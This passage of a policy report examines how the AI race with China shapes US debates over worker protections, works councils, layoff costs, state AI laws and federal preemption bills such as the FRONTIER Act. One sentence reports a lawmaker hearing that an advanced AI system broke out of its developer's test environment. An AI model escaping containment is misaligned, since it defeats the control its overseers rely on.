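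Some evidence supports the claim about growth. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared American industries and found that 10 percentage points more AI use was associated with 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend. They stress that this doesn't prove AI caused the growth. The claim about wages is less certain, because automation can raise output while average pay falls, as in the ten-task economy described earlier.

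Atkinson's objection fits some union proposals much better than others. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters backed a bill to require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. A taxi company has little reason to buy driverless cars if it still has to pay someone to sit in each one. In California, unions backed a bill to require that a person review automated decisions to dismiss or discipline workers, which would slow down managers but not affect most uses of AI. Oregon lawmakers, with the support of the state's nurses' association, banned AI systems from using the title "nurse", which should cost almost nothing.

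Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO rejected the "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights, arguing that AI must benefit everyone if it is truly to boost the economy. In April 2026 she took a harder line, calling the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

The first argument implies that protecting workers wouldn't slow the country down, while the second implies that some loss of speed would be worth it. The first is plausible for a rule that requires dismissals to be reviewed, but not for one that requires an operator in every driverless taxi. The second could justify either rule, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks losing to China would be a disaster.

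### The cheapest measures

The measures below run from the least to the most likely to reduce the American lead.

| Measure | Contests it could affect | Likely cost to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting layoffs | Adoption | Almost none |
| Retraining | Adoption | None, and it might help |
| Bargaining over workplace AI | Adoption, and military use if it covers defence staff | Probably small |
| Taxes on automation | Adoption, and AGI through developers' revenue | Depends on the rate |
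| Halting construction | All four, but mainly AGI | Large if it lasts |

Large employers already have to give notice of big layoffs under the WARN Act of 1988. Requiring them to say whether AI was a reason would add a little paperwork. Some free-market economists also want better data. Sharfuddin (2026), a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, told a House subcommittee that the government needs to better measure how firms and workers use AI before it can judge the effects.

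Getting honest answers would be harder than paying for the paperwork. An employer could blame weak sales, or say that the software wasn't really AI. Such disputes already occur in Germany, where employees elect works councils to represent them at their workplace. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports that 28 percent of works council members surveyed said they disagreed with management about what counts as AI. Sellers of personnel software may also play down the AI in their products to avoid the councils' scrutiny, according to *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026).

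Retraining costs public money but doesn't delay anyone's use of AI. Whether it speeds up adoption is less clear. Bick and colleagues found that workers were much more likely to use AI if their employers encouraged it and supplied the tools, but that AI training made no clear difference. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), which used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, found that people whose jobs suited AI were more likely to use it in countries with more workplace training of all kinds. Neither study covered courses for people who had lost their jobs, and the main reason to pay for those is to help the people who take them.

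### Where workers have a formal say

Bargaining has attracted more research, because several European countries already give employees a say over new technology. In Germany, employees can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer must consult the council about new technology and needs its agreement on matters such as monitoring. If the council vetoes a dismissal, only a labour court can overrule the veto.

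In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched production workers at these plants with similar workers at plants without robots, then compared the results for plants with and without a works council. A council made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs at the plant after the robots arrived.

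Plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots than plants without them, and they had about as many robots per worker. They bought more of the large robots that work behind safety fences, which are usually more productive, and trained more of their staff while introducing robots. Afterwards, their output per worker was about 30 percent higher than at similar plants without a council. Before the robots arrived, the difference had been about 12 percent, which could have been chance.

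The economists suggest that a council makes it harder to replace people with a machine that is only slightly better, so companies buy robots only when the gain is large. This would help both workers and productivity. But the comparison covers a few hundred plants at most, and the economists don't claim that it shows cause and effect. Well-run companies might choose better robots with or without a council.

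The plants with councils also hired fewer people around the time they installed robots. This is a concern for the United States, where the clearest sign of trouble so far is weak hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Stronger bargaining rights could protect people who already have jobs while making it even harder for graduates to get one.

Italy offers a better test of cause and effect, because employees there can set up a representative body only in firms with more than 15 workers. Firms just above and below that size should otherwise be similar. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, found that representation raised investment in advanced digital tools, such as big-data analytics, by 6 percentage points, but had no clear effect on investment in robots. The results varied with the method and may not apply to large companies.

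Other studies are less encouraging. Belloc and colleagues cite earlier German research in which plants with works councils used less digital technology, except where many employees did physically demanding work. *Areas of Conflict and the Role of Works Councils* (Stettes, 2024) found no significant difference between German firms with and without works councils in how many digital technologies they had recently introduced.

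Most of this research concerns robots and older software. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker voice and AI adoption*, which describes a new project on German works councils, calls the subject "largely unstudied". Krzywdzinski and Wotschack show that AI can spread quickly where councils exist. Among the companies they surveyed, all of which had councils, the share using AI in regular operations rose from 50 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025. But the survey offers no comparison with companies that lack councils. Only about half of the councils reported regular involvement in new technology, so some of the growth may have happened because managers ignored their councils.

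Comparing countries gives a rough upper limit on the effect of protecting workers. Bick and colleagues found that 43 percent of American workers used AI at work in early 2026, compared with an average of 32 percent in six European countries. Differences in workers, jobs and companies explained just over half of that gap, leaving about 5 percentage points. If European labour rules explained all the rest, and if AI use caused the productivity growth associated with it, the rules would have lowered productivity by about 1.5 points over three years. That loss is significant but unlikely to decide a contest with China.

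They may well explain less than that. Swedish unions are far stronger than American ones, yet the mix of workers and companies explains Sweden's entire gap with the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) reports that in five of the six countries, this mix and employers' encouragement together account for more than 95 percent of the gap.

Labour rules could still affect AI adoption by limiting what managers can do. Employers that promote people for performance and act on poor work also do more to encourage AI use, and union contracts or dismissal laws can restrict both practices. Labour law might also influence which industries a country has.

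Bargaining could also affect military use of AI, because the AFL-CIO's demands cover public agencies and the Pentagon employs hundreds of thousands of civilians. An exemption for urgent military systems would remove most of that risk.

### When layoffs become expensive

The strongest evidence that worker protection can hold back technology comes from the cost of dismissing people. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) examined about 250 restructuring plans at large listed companies. Laying off a worker cost the equivalent of 31 months of average pay in Germany, compared with 7 in the United States. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, set aside €140 million for 500 layoffs in Germany in 2024, or €280,000 each, about 50 months of its average pay.

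These costs matter most for research that often fails. Suppose a company hires engineers for a three-year project with an 80 percent chance of failure, and would dismiss them all if it failed. At the American layoff cost, the company should expect to pay about 42 months of salary per engineer, including the 36 months they work. At the German cost, it should expect to pay about 61 months, which might make the same project not worth starting.

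Coatanlem and Coste found that technology and biotechnology companies spend less on research in countries where layoffs cost more. This is directly relevant to the AGI contest because it affects the companies that develop AI. But the study covers few countries, which also differ in their universities, investors and markets. Coatanlem and Coste also campaign for a fairly narrow change in the law, which would make it cheaper to dismiss high earners and leave protection for everyone else in place.

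Layoffs in Denmark and Switzerland cost only two or three months of pay. Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous support for people between jobs, a system known as "flexicurity". Its private research spending rose sharply after it adopted this system. If the United States wanted to protect workers without discouraging risky research, it could pay for similar support and keep layoffs cheap. That would not satisfy people who think, as Pope Leo XIV and Hawley do, that losing work harms people even when they keep their income.

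### Automation taxes and a halt to construction

A tax on automation would slow adoption, as Atkinson fears, because its purpose is to make replacing workers less attractive. The size of the effect would depend on the rate. Ending a tax advantage that software has over labour would slow adoption much less than a heavy charge on every job that AI replaced. If companies bought less AI, developers would also have less money for research.

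Some economists would accept that loss. Findeisen and colleagues cite Beraja and Zorzi, who calculate that a government should slow automation if displaced workers take a long time to find new jobs and can't borrow to get by. But their argument is about the welfare of a country's own people and doesn't include a foreign rival that keeps automating.

Halting data centre construction would have a much larger effect, because it would limit the compute available to train and run models. If American compute stopped growing and Chinese compute doubled every year, the sevenfold lead that Rhodium Group forecasts for 2027 would disappear in just under three years. In practice, a moratorium would probably shrink the lead more slowly, since companies could put newer chips in existing buildings or build abroad. The national halt that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed would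 last until Congress passed safeguards, so its effect would depend on how long that took.

A halt would also put some workers out of a job. It could protect an accountant from automation for another year or two while immediately putting an electrician who builds data centres out of work. Unions see opportunities for their members in building data centres, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

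### Could protection help America win?

Some people argue that protecting workers would speed up adoption by making the public trust AI. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that the country that uses AI most widely will win, and that China may already be years ahead. China installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. In a 2025 survey, 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald therefore treat independent testing, worker protections and a fair share of the benefits as conditions for adoption, though they accept that this approach may look slower at first.

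The survey doesn't show that worker protections create trust. The essay itself says that Beijing spread AI quickly with much weaker protection for privacy and civil liberties. It attributes China's optimism largely to decades in which new technology arrived alongside rising living standards. If that is right, Americans may need to see higher pay or better services before they trust AI, and a right to consultation would build trust only if it led to those gains.

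Distrust doesn't always prevent adoption, either. More than four in ten American workers already use AI despite low trust in it, and Jeffrey Ding thinks China is worse than the United States at spreading technology. Better evidence comes from inside companies, where Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that German employees accepted AI more readily if they and their works council had been involved in introducing it, though companies that involve their staff may be better employers in other ways.

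The essay's case is strongest in the contest over adoption. Someone who expects AGI within two years won't accept a slower start in return for wider use later. But distrust can also delay AGI, because communities can refuse to host the data centres that developers need. By July 2026, more than 300 local bans were in place, and New York had just adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest sites.

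### Which aim gives way?

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, cited those bans in a speech on 29 July 2026 at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. He called the contest with China an "existential race" but put American workers first among his five concerns. He grew up in Bloomsburg, where a carpet mill employed 2,000 people before globalisation brought mass layoffs. He said the country must not repeat that mistake.

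For workers, Senator Dave McCormick proposed more grants for short-term training, help from employers in adapting to AI, and wider ownership of AI companies (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address*, 2026). None of these proposals would restrict how employers use AI. He rejected a construction moratorium and called a comprehensive set of AI rules "a fool's errand". He wanted innovation to remain "the default" and any regulatory review to be "swift and light", except for models that pose credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks.

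McCormick would let the government delay a model to prevent an attack, but he proposes no delay to protect workers. He does ask data-centre developers to pay for their own power, hire locally and be open about their plans, because he thinks communities are refusing projects from an industry they don't trust. So he is willing to ask companies for costly concessions when those would help them build faster.

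Mark Muro, a senior fellow at Brookings, tried to combine the same aims in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2026. In *Less Hype, More Help*, Muro (2026) said that AI should above all be "pro-human and pro-community". He proposed federal action on research, regional technology centres, talent, infrastructure and worker security. For worker security, he suggested rapid retraining, wage insurance, health cover that people keep when they change jobs, and temporary income support for displaced workers who retrain. He also wanted some federal research grants to go to pro-worker AI.

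Muro is more specific than McCormick about helping people who lose their jobs, and his proposals would reduce the United States' lead little, if at all. But he justifies worker security mainly by saying that it would "smooth adoption, keep talent engaged, and maintain morale". That reason holds only when protecting workers helps adoption. If a company could introduce AI faster by monitoring its staff more closely or refusing to negotiate with them, the same reasoning would support letting it do so. Muro would need a separate commitment to workers' rights in order to object, and his programme places no new duties on employers.

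## How has the race argument shaped the fight over state AI laws?

Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, and none became law, according to a count cited in Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. States have written most US rules on AI instead. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares, and many other states had passed narrower laws on subjects such as deepfakes. People who want the federal government to override these laws often cite the race with China as a reason.

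### The argument step by step

Their argument has three steps:

1. States write different rules, and following many sets of rules costs more than following one.
2. The extra cost slows American AI companies down.
3. Chinese companies don't bear this cost, so they gain ground.

The first step can involve confusing the cost of having different rules with the cost of having any rules. Suppose three states have AI laws. Following the strictest would cost a developer $3.5 million a year, and following all three would cost only $4 million, because most of the work is the same. A federal law as strict as the strictest state's would save the developer $0.5 million a year. A federal ban on state laws, with nothing in their place, would save $4 million, but $3.5 million of that would come from having no rules at all.

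Differences between state laws matter more when the rules conflict. If one state required a feature that another prohibited, no single product could comply with both laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that states disagree on key definitions and on which companies and models to cover. But it describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" trying different approaches, and Congress could learn from the results.

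The second step depends on which companies pay. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would hardly notice another $4 million a year, or 0.12 percent of its spending. It would worry more about delays, for example if a state required an audit before each release. For a start-up with ten employees, the paperwork alone could be a serious burden. So the argument is strongest for small companies, which matter more in the contests over adoption and market share than in the contest to reach AGI.

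As for the third step, a state can apply its law to every company that does business there, including Chinese ones. The law would be much harder to enforce against a developer in Hangzhou that lets anyone download its models, so American companies would probably bear more of the burden. Even then, China would gain little if the delay were small compared with the American lead.

The argument supports a single national standard but doesn't settle how strict it should be, and much of the fight since 2024 has been about strictness. Someone who accepts all three steps could still want Congress to adopt California's rules for the whole country.

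### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, which mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

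Andreessen Horowitz cited the race with China on its website as a reason to oppose the bill. OpenAI told Wiener in a letter that AI needed federal rules because of its importance to American competitiveness and national security, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Other opponents, including several California Democrats in Congress, worried about its effect on university researchers and developers who share their models freely.

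The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used for a critical decision might be more dangerous. He also wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that separate state rules are the main problem. He may have had reasons he left out, such as the industry's importance to California's economy, but the record does not show that fear of China led to the veto.

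A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The plan must also cover internal governance and how the developer protects unreleased models and responds to incidents.

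### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans tried a much broader solution in May 2025. They added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the large tax and spending bill that President Trump wanted. The moratorium covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions, such as laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill by one vote. Because the moratorium came with no federal safety rules, it would have made requirements uniform for companies mostly by removing them.

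Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, led the effort in the Senate and argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the measure to winning the AI race. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants America to stay well ahead of China, called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against it, and so did 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. The governors defended the right of states to protect their residents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was concerned about children and about her state's musicians, whom a 2024 Tennessee law protects against AI imitations of their voices.

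Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemption applied only if a state law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said companies would use those words to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to save. Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

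That result makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove it because, once the compromise had collapsed, he had nothing to gain by losing a close vote. Republicans were using a special process that let them pass budget measures without Democratic votes, so he had to present the moratorium as a condition on federal money for the states. That gave senators from rural states another reason to dislike it. Still, the vote shows that the warning about China was not enough to keep the Republican majority united when governors, parents' groups and the music industry opposed the moratorium.

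### From the defence bill to an executive order

Republicans tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new legislative language, which House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to put in the annual defence bill. Trump urged Congress to adopt one federal standard, in that bill or a separate one, and wrote that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

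The argument about China suited a defence bill, but governors and state legislators from both parties again objected to preempting state AI laws, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill in early December.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its opening section describes the United States as being in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and argues that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation in order to win. The order told federal agencies to:

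- set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court
- identify state laws that conflict with the administration's policy
- withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws it considers onerous
- consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones
- draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state laws.

Under the order, this proposal should leave some state laws alone, including those on children's safety, data centre infrastructure and how state governments use AI. After the defeat in July, the White House had a good reason to concede on children's safety in advance.

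A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but he can ask a court to strike it down, attach conditions to federal money if Congress has given him that power, or ask Congress to act. The privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt to preempt them since Trump's executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By October, the conflict over Colorado's AI law, which Trump had criticised by name in the order, was in court.

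States continued to regulate AI after Trump signed the order. Just over a week later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026. Some legislators may still have dropped or weakened bills because they feared losing federal money, which a count of the laws passed would not show.

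### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026, the White House released the proposal Trump had ordered, a legislative framework with seven parts. The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and, in particular, to keep states from regulating how companies develop AI. It argued that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their control over where companies may build data centres, and their rules for their own use of AI.

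In its framework, the White House also took up some of its opponents' concerns. It asked for tools to help parents protect their children online, protection for households from the cost of powering data centres, and training for workers. But it opposed a new federal agency to regulate AI. The framework offered much more than the 2025 moratorium, though little to replace state laws on the dangers of frontier models.

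It had no legal force, and the administration still needed Democratic votes, because a bill outside the budget process normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and Republicans had 53 seats.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them. The draft would set federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

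Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The government would license private organisations to check whether the plans reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would run the system, and its budget would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

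The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) sorts state laws into three groups. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by turning their main requirements into national ones, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would preempt a California law that makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, sound and video. It would preserve laws on how people use AI and general laws on civil rights, privacy, copyright and the workplace.

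Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. A company would still have to publish a safety plan under a federalised law, but the difference matters much less to a state legislature, which could not strengthen either kind of law for three years.

Obernolte said the draft would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted the country to set the global standard. Neither named China in the statement announcing the draft. Trahan's office made the economic argument more explicitly, pointing out that California's rule on training data applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier labs, while the draft would put the burden on the largest companies.

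Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, and that state legislators protect families when Congress stalls. ARI advertised against preemption in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws already did more for children and consumers.

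The draft addresses part of this objection, since a law limiting how a company may offer a chatbot to children concerns use and would still be allowed. But the line between development and use isn't always clear. A state might require developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, or to test a hiring system for bias before selling it to employers. A company could argue that either law regulates development. Because of this uncertainty, unions also have reason to worry about a bill whose text leaves workplace protections alone.

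Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed the preemption. So did House Democrats' AI commission, which said on the day of release that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Among Republicans, Scalise supported preemption but wanted a bill from the House Energy and Commerce Committee instead of Obernolte's. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that parts of the industry also disliked the draft.

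The legal research institute LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it in that form. It would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan's next version moved in that direction.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill covered only the most powerful models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It left out much of the draft, which had also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

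A developer's duties would grow with its size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a safety plan and an annual audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed outside body for continuous checks.

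The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) also describes an emergency power that critics of the June draft could count as a gain. The Commerce secretary could suspend work on a model, or its use, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, though the secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day.

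The preemption also became narrower. States could not place new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and checks, or incident reporting. Laws about how companies deploy AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases would remain. The new clause does not seem to cover California's training-data and watermarking laws, which the June draft would have overridden. But the summary mentions no expiry date, whereas the June draft would have returned power to the states after three years.

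The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons for the bill. Obernolte wanted America to remain "the global leader in AI", Trahan wanted it to stay competitive, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, warned against a "fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, came closest to mentioning China. She had just heard that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's test environment, and she argued that America needed both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Houchin was using the race to argue for some rules, whereas supporters of preemption in 2025 had mostly used it to argue for removing them.

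In its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had included protection for whistleblowers, so the July bill was not stronger in every respect.

### The revisions of 19 November

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to her press release (via Targeted News Service).

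On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers, fine those that break the rules, and let the government stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, who represents Utah, wanted to leave room for her state to set its own safeguards. Beyer called the outline a path to a safer future for the country and the world. None of the three mentioned China or the race in the announcement.

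| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety rules in return |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others that impose undue burdens | Few for frontier models |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on AI development, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports |
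| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The same, plus emergency orders |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Would let states go further | Safety plans, incident reports, emergency powers |

### What did the argument cause?

In May 2025, supporters of preemption wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws and offered nothing in return. By July 2026, they were offering federal safety rules in exchange for a narrow ban. The race argument helped keep preemption on the agenda through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a White House framework. But companies would probably have asked for preemption of AI laws anyway, because they have long wanted Congress to override state laws on other subjects, such as privacy, where China was a much smaller part of the case.

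The argument seems to have had most influence on the president. Trump used it before he signed the December order and cited it in the order as a central reason. That doesn't prove it was his main motive, because he also criticized state laws in the order for supposedly building ideology into AI models, and many of his supporters in the industry wanted fewer rules. Three days before signing, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. A president who cared most about beating China to AGI would be unlikely to sign the order and allow those sales in the same week, although one who wanted American companies to win customers worldwide might.

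Congress heard the same argument and did not pass preemption. Federalism partly explains this. Seventeen Republican governors opposed their own party's leaders, and in 2026 Maloy still wants room for Utah to make its own laws. But federalism doesn't explain why Democrats, who often favour national rules, also resisted.

Child safety was one of Blackburn's main reasons for opposing the moratorium in July 2025, but it was not the only obstacle. The FRONTIER Act exempts laws that protect children, and groups that work mainly on AI safety still opposed it. Similarly, the June draft promised to preserve labour laws but did not win the AFL-CIO's support.

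Party interest probably became more important as the midterms approached. Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' commission, told Roll Call in June that the commission would have its own framework ready by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year". If Democrats expect to write the law in six months, they have little reason to accept a compromise now. This motive doesn't explain the Republican revolt of 2025, when Democrats were in the minority and no election was near.

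Many opponents could also agree on a simpler objection, that Congress was asking states to give up real protections for weaker federal ones. Steinhauser's test of whether a bill protects as much as it preempts captures this objection. The objection fits both the 2025 vote, when states would have received almost nothing in return, and LawAI's willingness to accept a better bargain in 2026. The evidence is incomplete, though, because neither the June draft nor the July bill reached a full House vote, and narrowing the preemption brought in no new sponsors when the bill was introduced.

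The race argument may have influenced Congress even though preemption failed. Without it, members might have passed a strict federal law after the AI incidents of 2026. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson warned that a moratorium on AI development would cost America its edge over China, which shows that the argument still mattered to the people who decide which bills get a vote. It may have been more useful for blocking federal rules than for removing state ones, since a party leader can block a bill alone but needs a majority to preempt a state law.

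### Where the fight stood in December 2026

By early December Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI and no preemption of state AI laws. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which meets in January. Pending bills expire then, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but does not expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

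Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees this as an opening for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. But Trump has demanded uniform rules since 2025, and a bill that lets states go further than federal law would give him little of that. If the bill stops states from going further, it would lose the support of many Democrats, who now have the votes to pass it.

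## What has Congress done with bills to protect workers?

While Congress fought over state AI laws, its members also introduced bills about AI's effect on jobs. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers six bills introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026. Most of their provisions would improve data on AI's effects or support training. None of the six had become law by early December 2026.

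| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make companies and federal agencies report jobs lost and gained because of AI | In the Senate labour committee since November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Improve federal surveys and forecasts, and make employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs | In the Senate labour committee; subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
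| AI Workforce Training Act | Give employers a tax credit for training staff in AI | In the House Ways and Means Committee |
| Workforce of the Future Act | Fund training with tens of millions of dollars in grants | Introduced in December 2025 |
| Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act | Support training for workers whom automation may displace | Introduced by March 2026 |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Set up a commission on AI and the economy | Introduced by March 2026 |

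Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who also wants to ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, sponsors the PREPARE Act. Two other Republicans and two Democrats have joined him. The bill would have the Labor Department hire AI experts, set up a research hub and forecast which occupations AI will change most. Companies could voluntarily share data on how they use AI, but an employer planning a mass layoff would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor. The amounts listed for the bill in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* add up to $53.5 million over five years, less than AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional races. Part of the money would fund a $6 million prize competition for accurate short-term forecasts of AI's effects on work, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025).

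Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of the cost of training their staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. A company that spent $5,000 on someone's course would get $1,500 back. The credit would not help people who had already lost their jobs, and some of the money would go to companies that would have paid for the training anyway.

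GovAI doubts that employers can reliably say which layoffs AI caused. It also doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI displaced people more quickly than earlier technologies did. The second doubt has become more serious since AI progress sped up in 2026. If a pilot began in 2027 and took two years to run and evaluate, Congress would have to wait until 2029 to learn how to help people displaced by 2027 models.

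### What employers would have to report

Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the Senate on 5 November 2025. All publicly traded companies and federal agencies would report to the Secretary of Labor, acting through the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The department would have 180 days to decide which private companies to include, and could take account of their size, revenue and industry. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to give the number of:

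- people it laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people it hired because it had adopted AI
- posts that someone held in the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill because of AI
- people it is retraining, or helping to retrain, because of AI.

In each case the change must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The department would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, and analyse the net effect on jobs twice a year.

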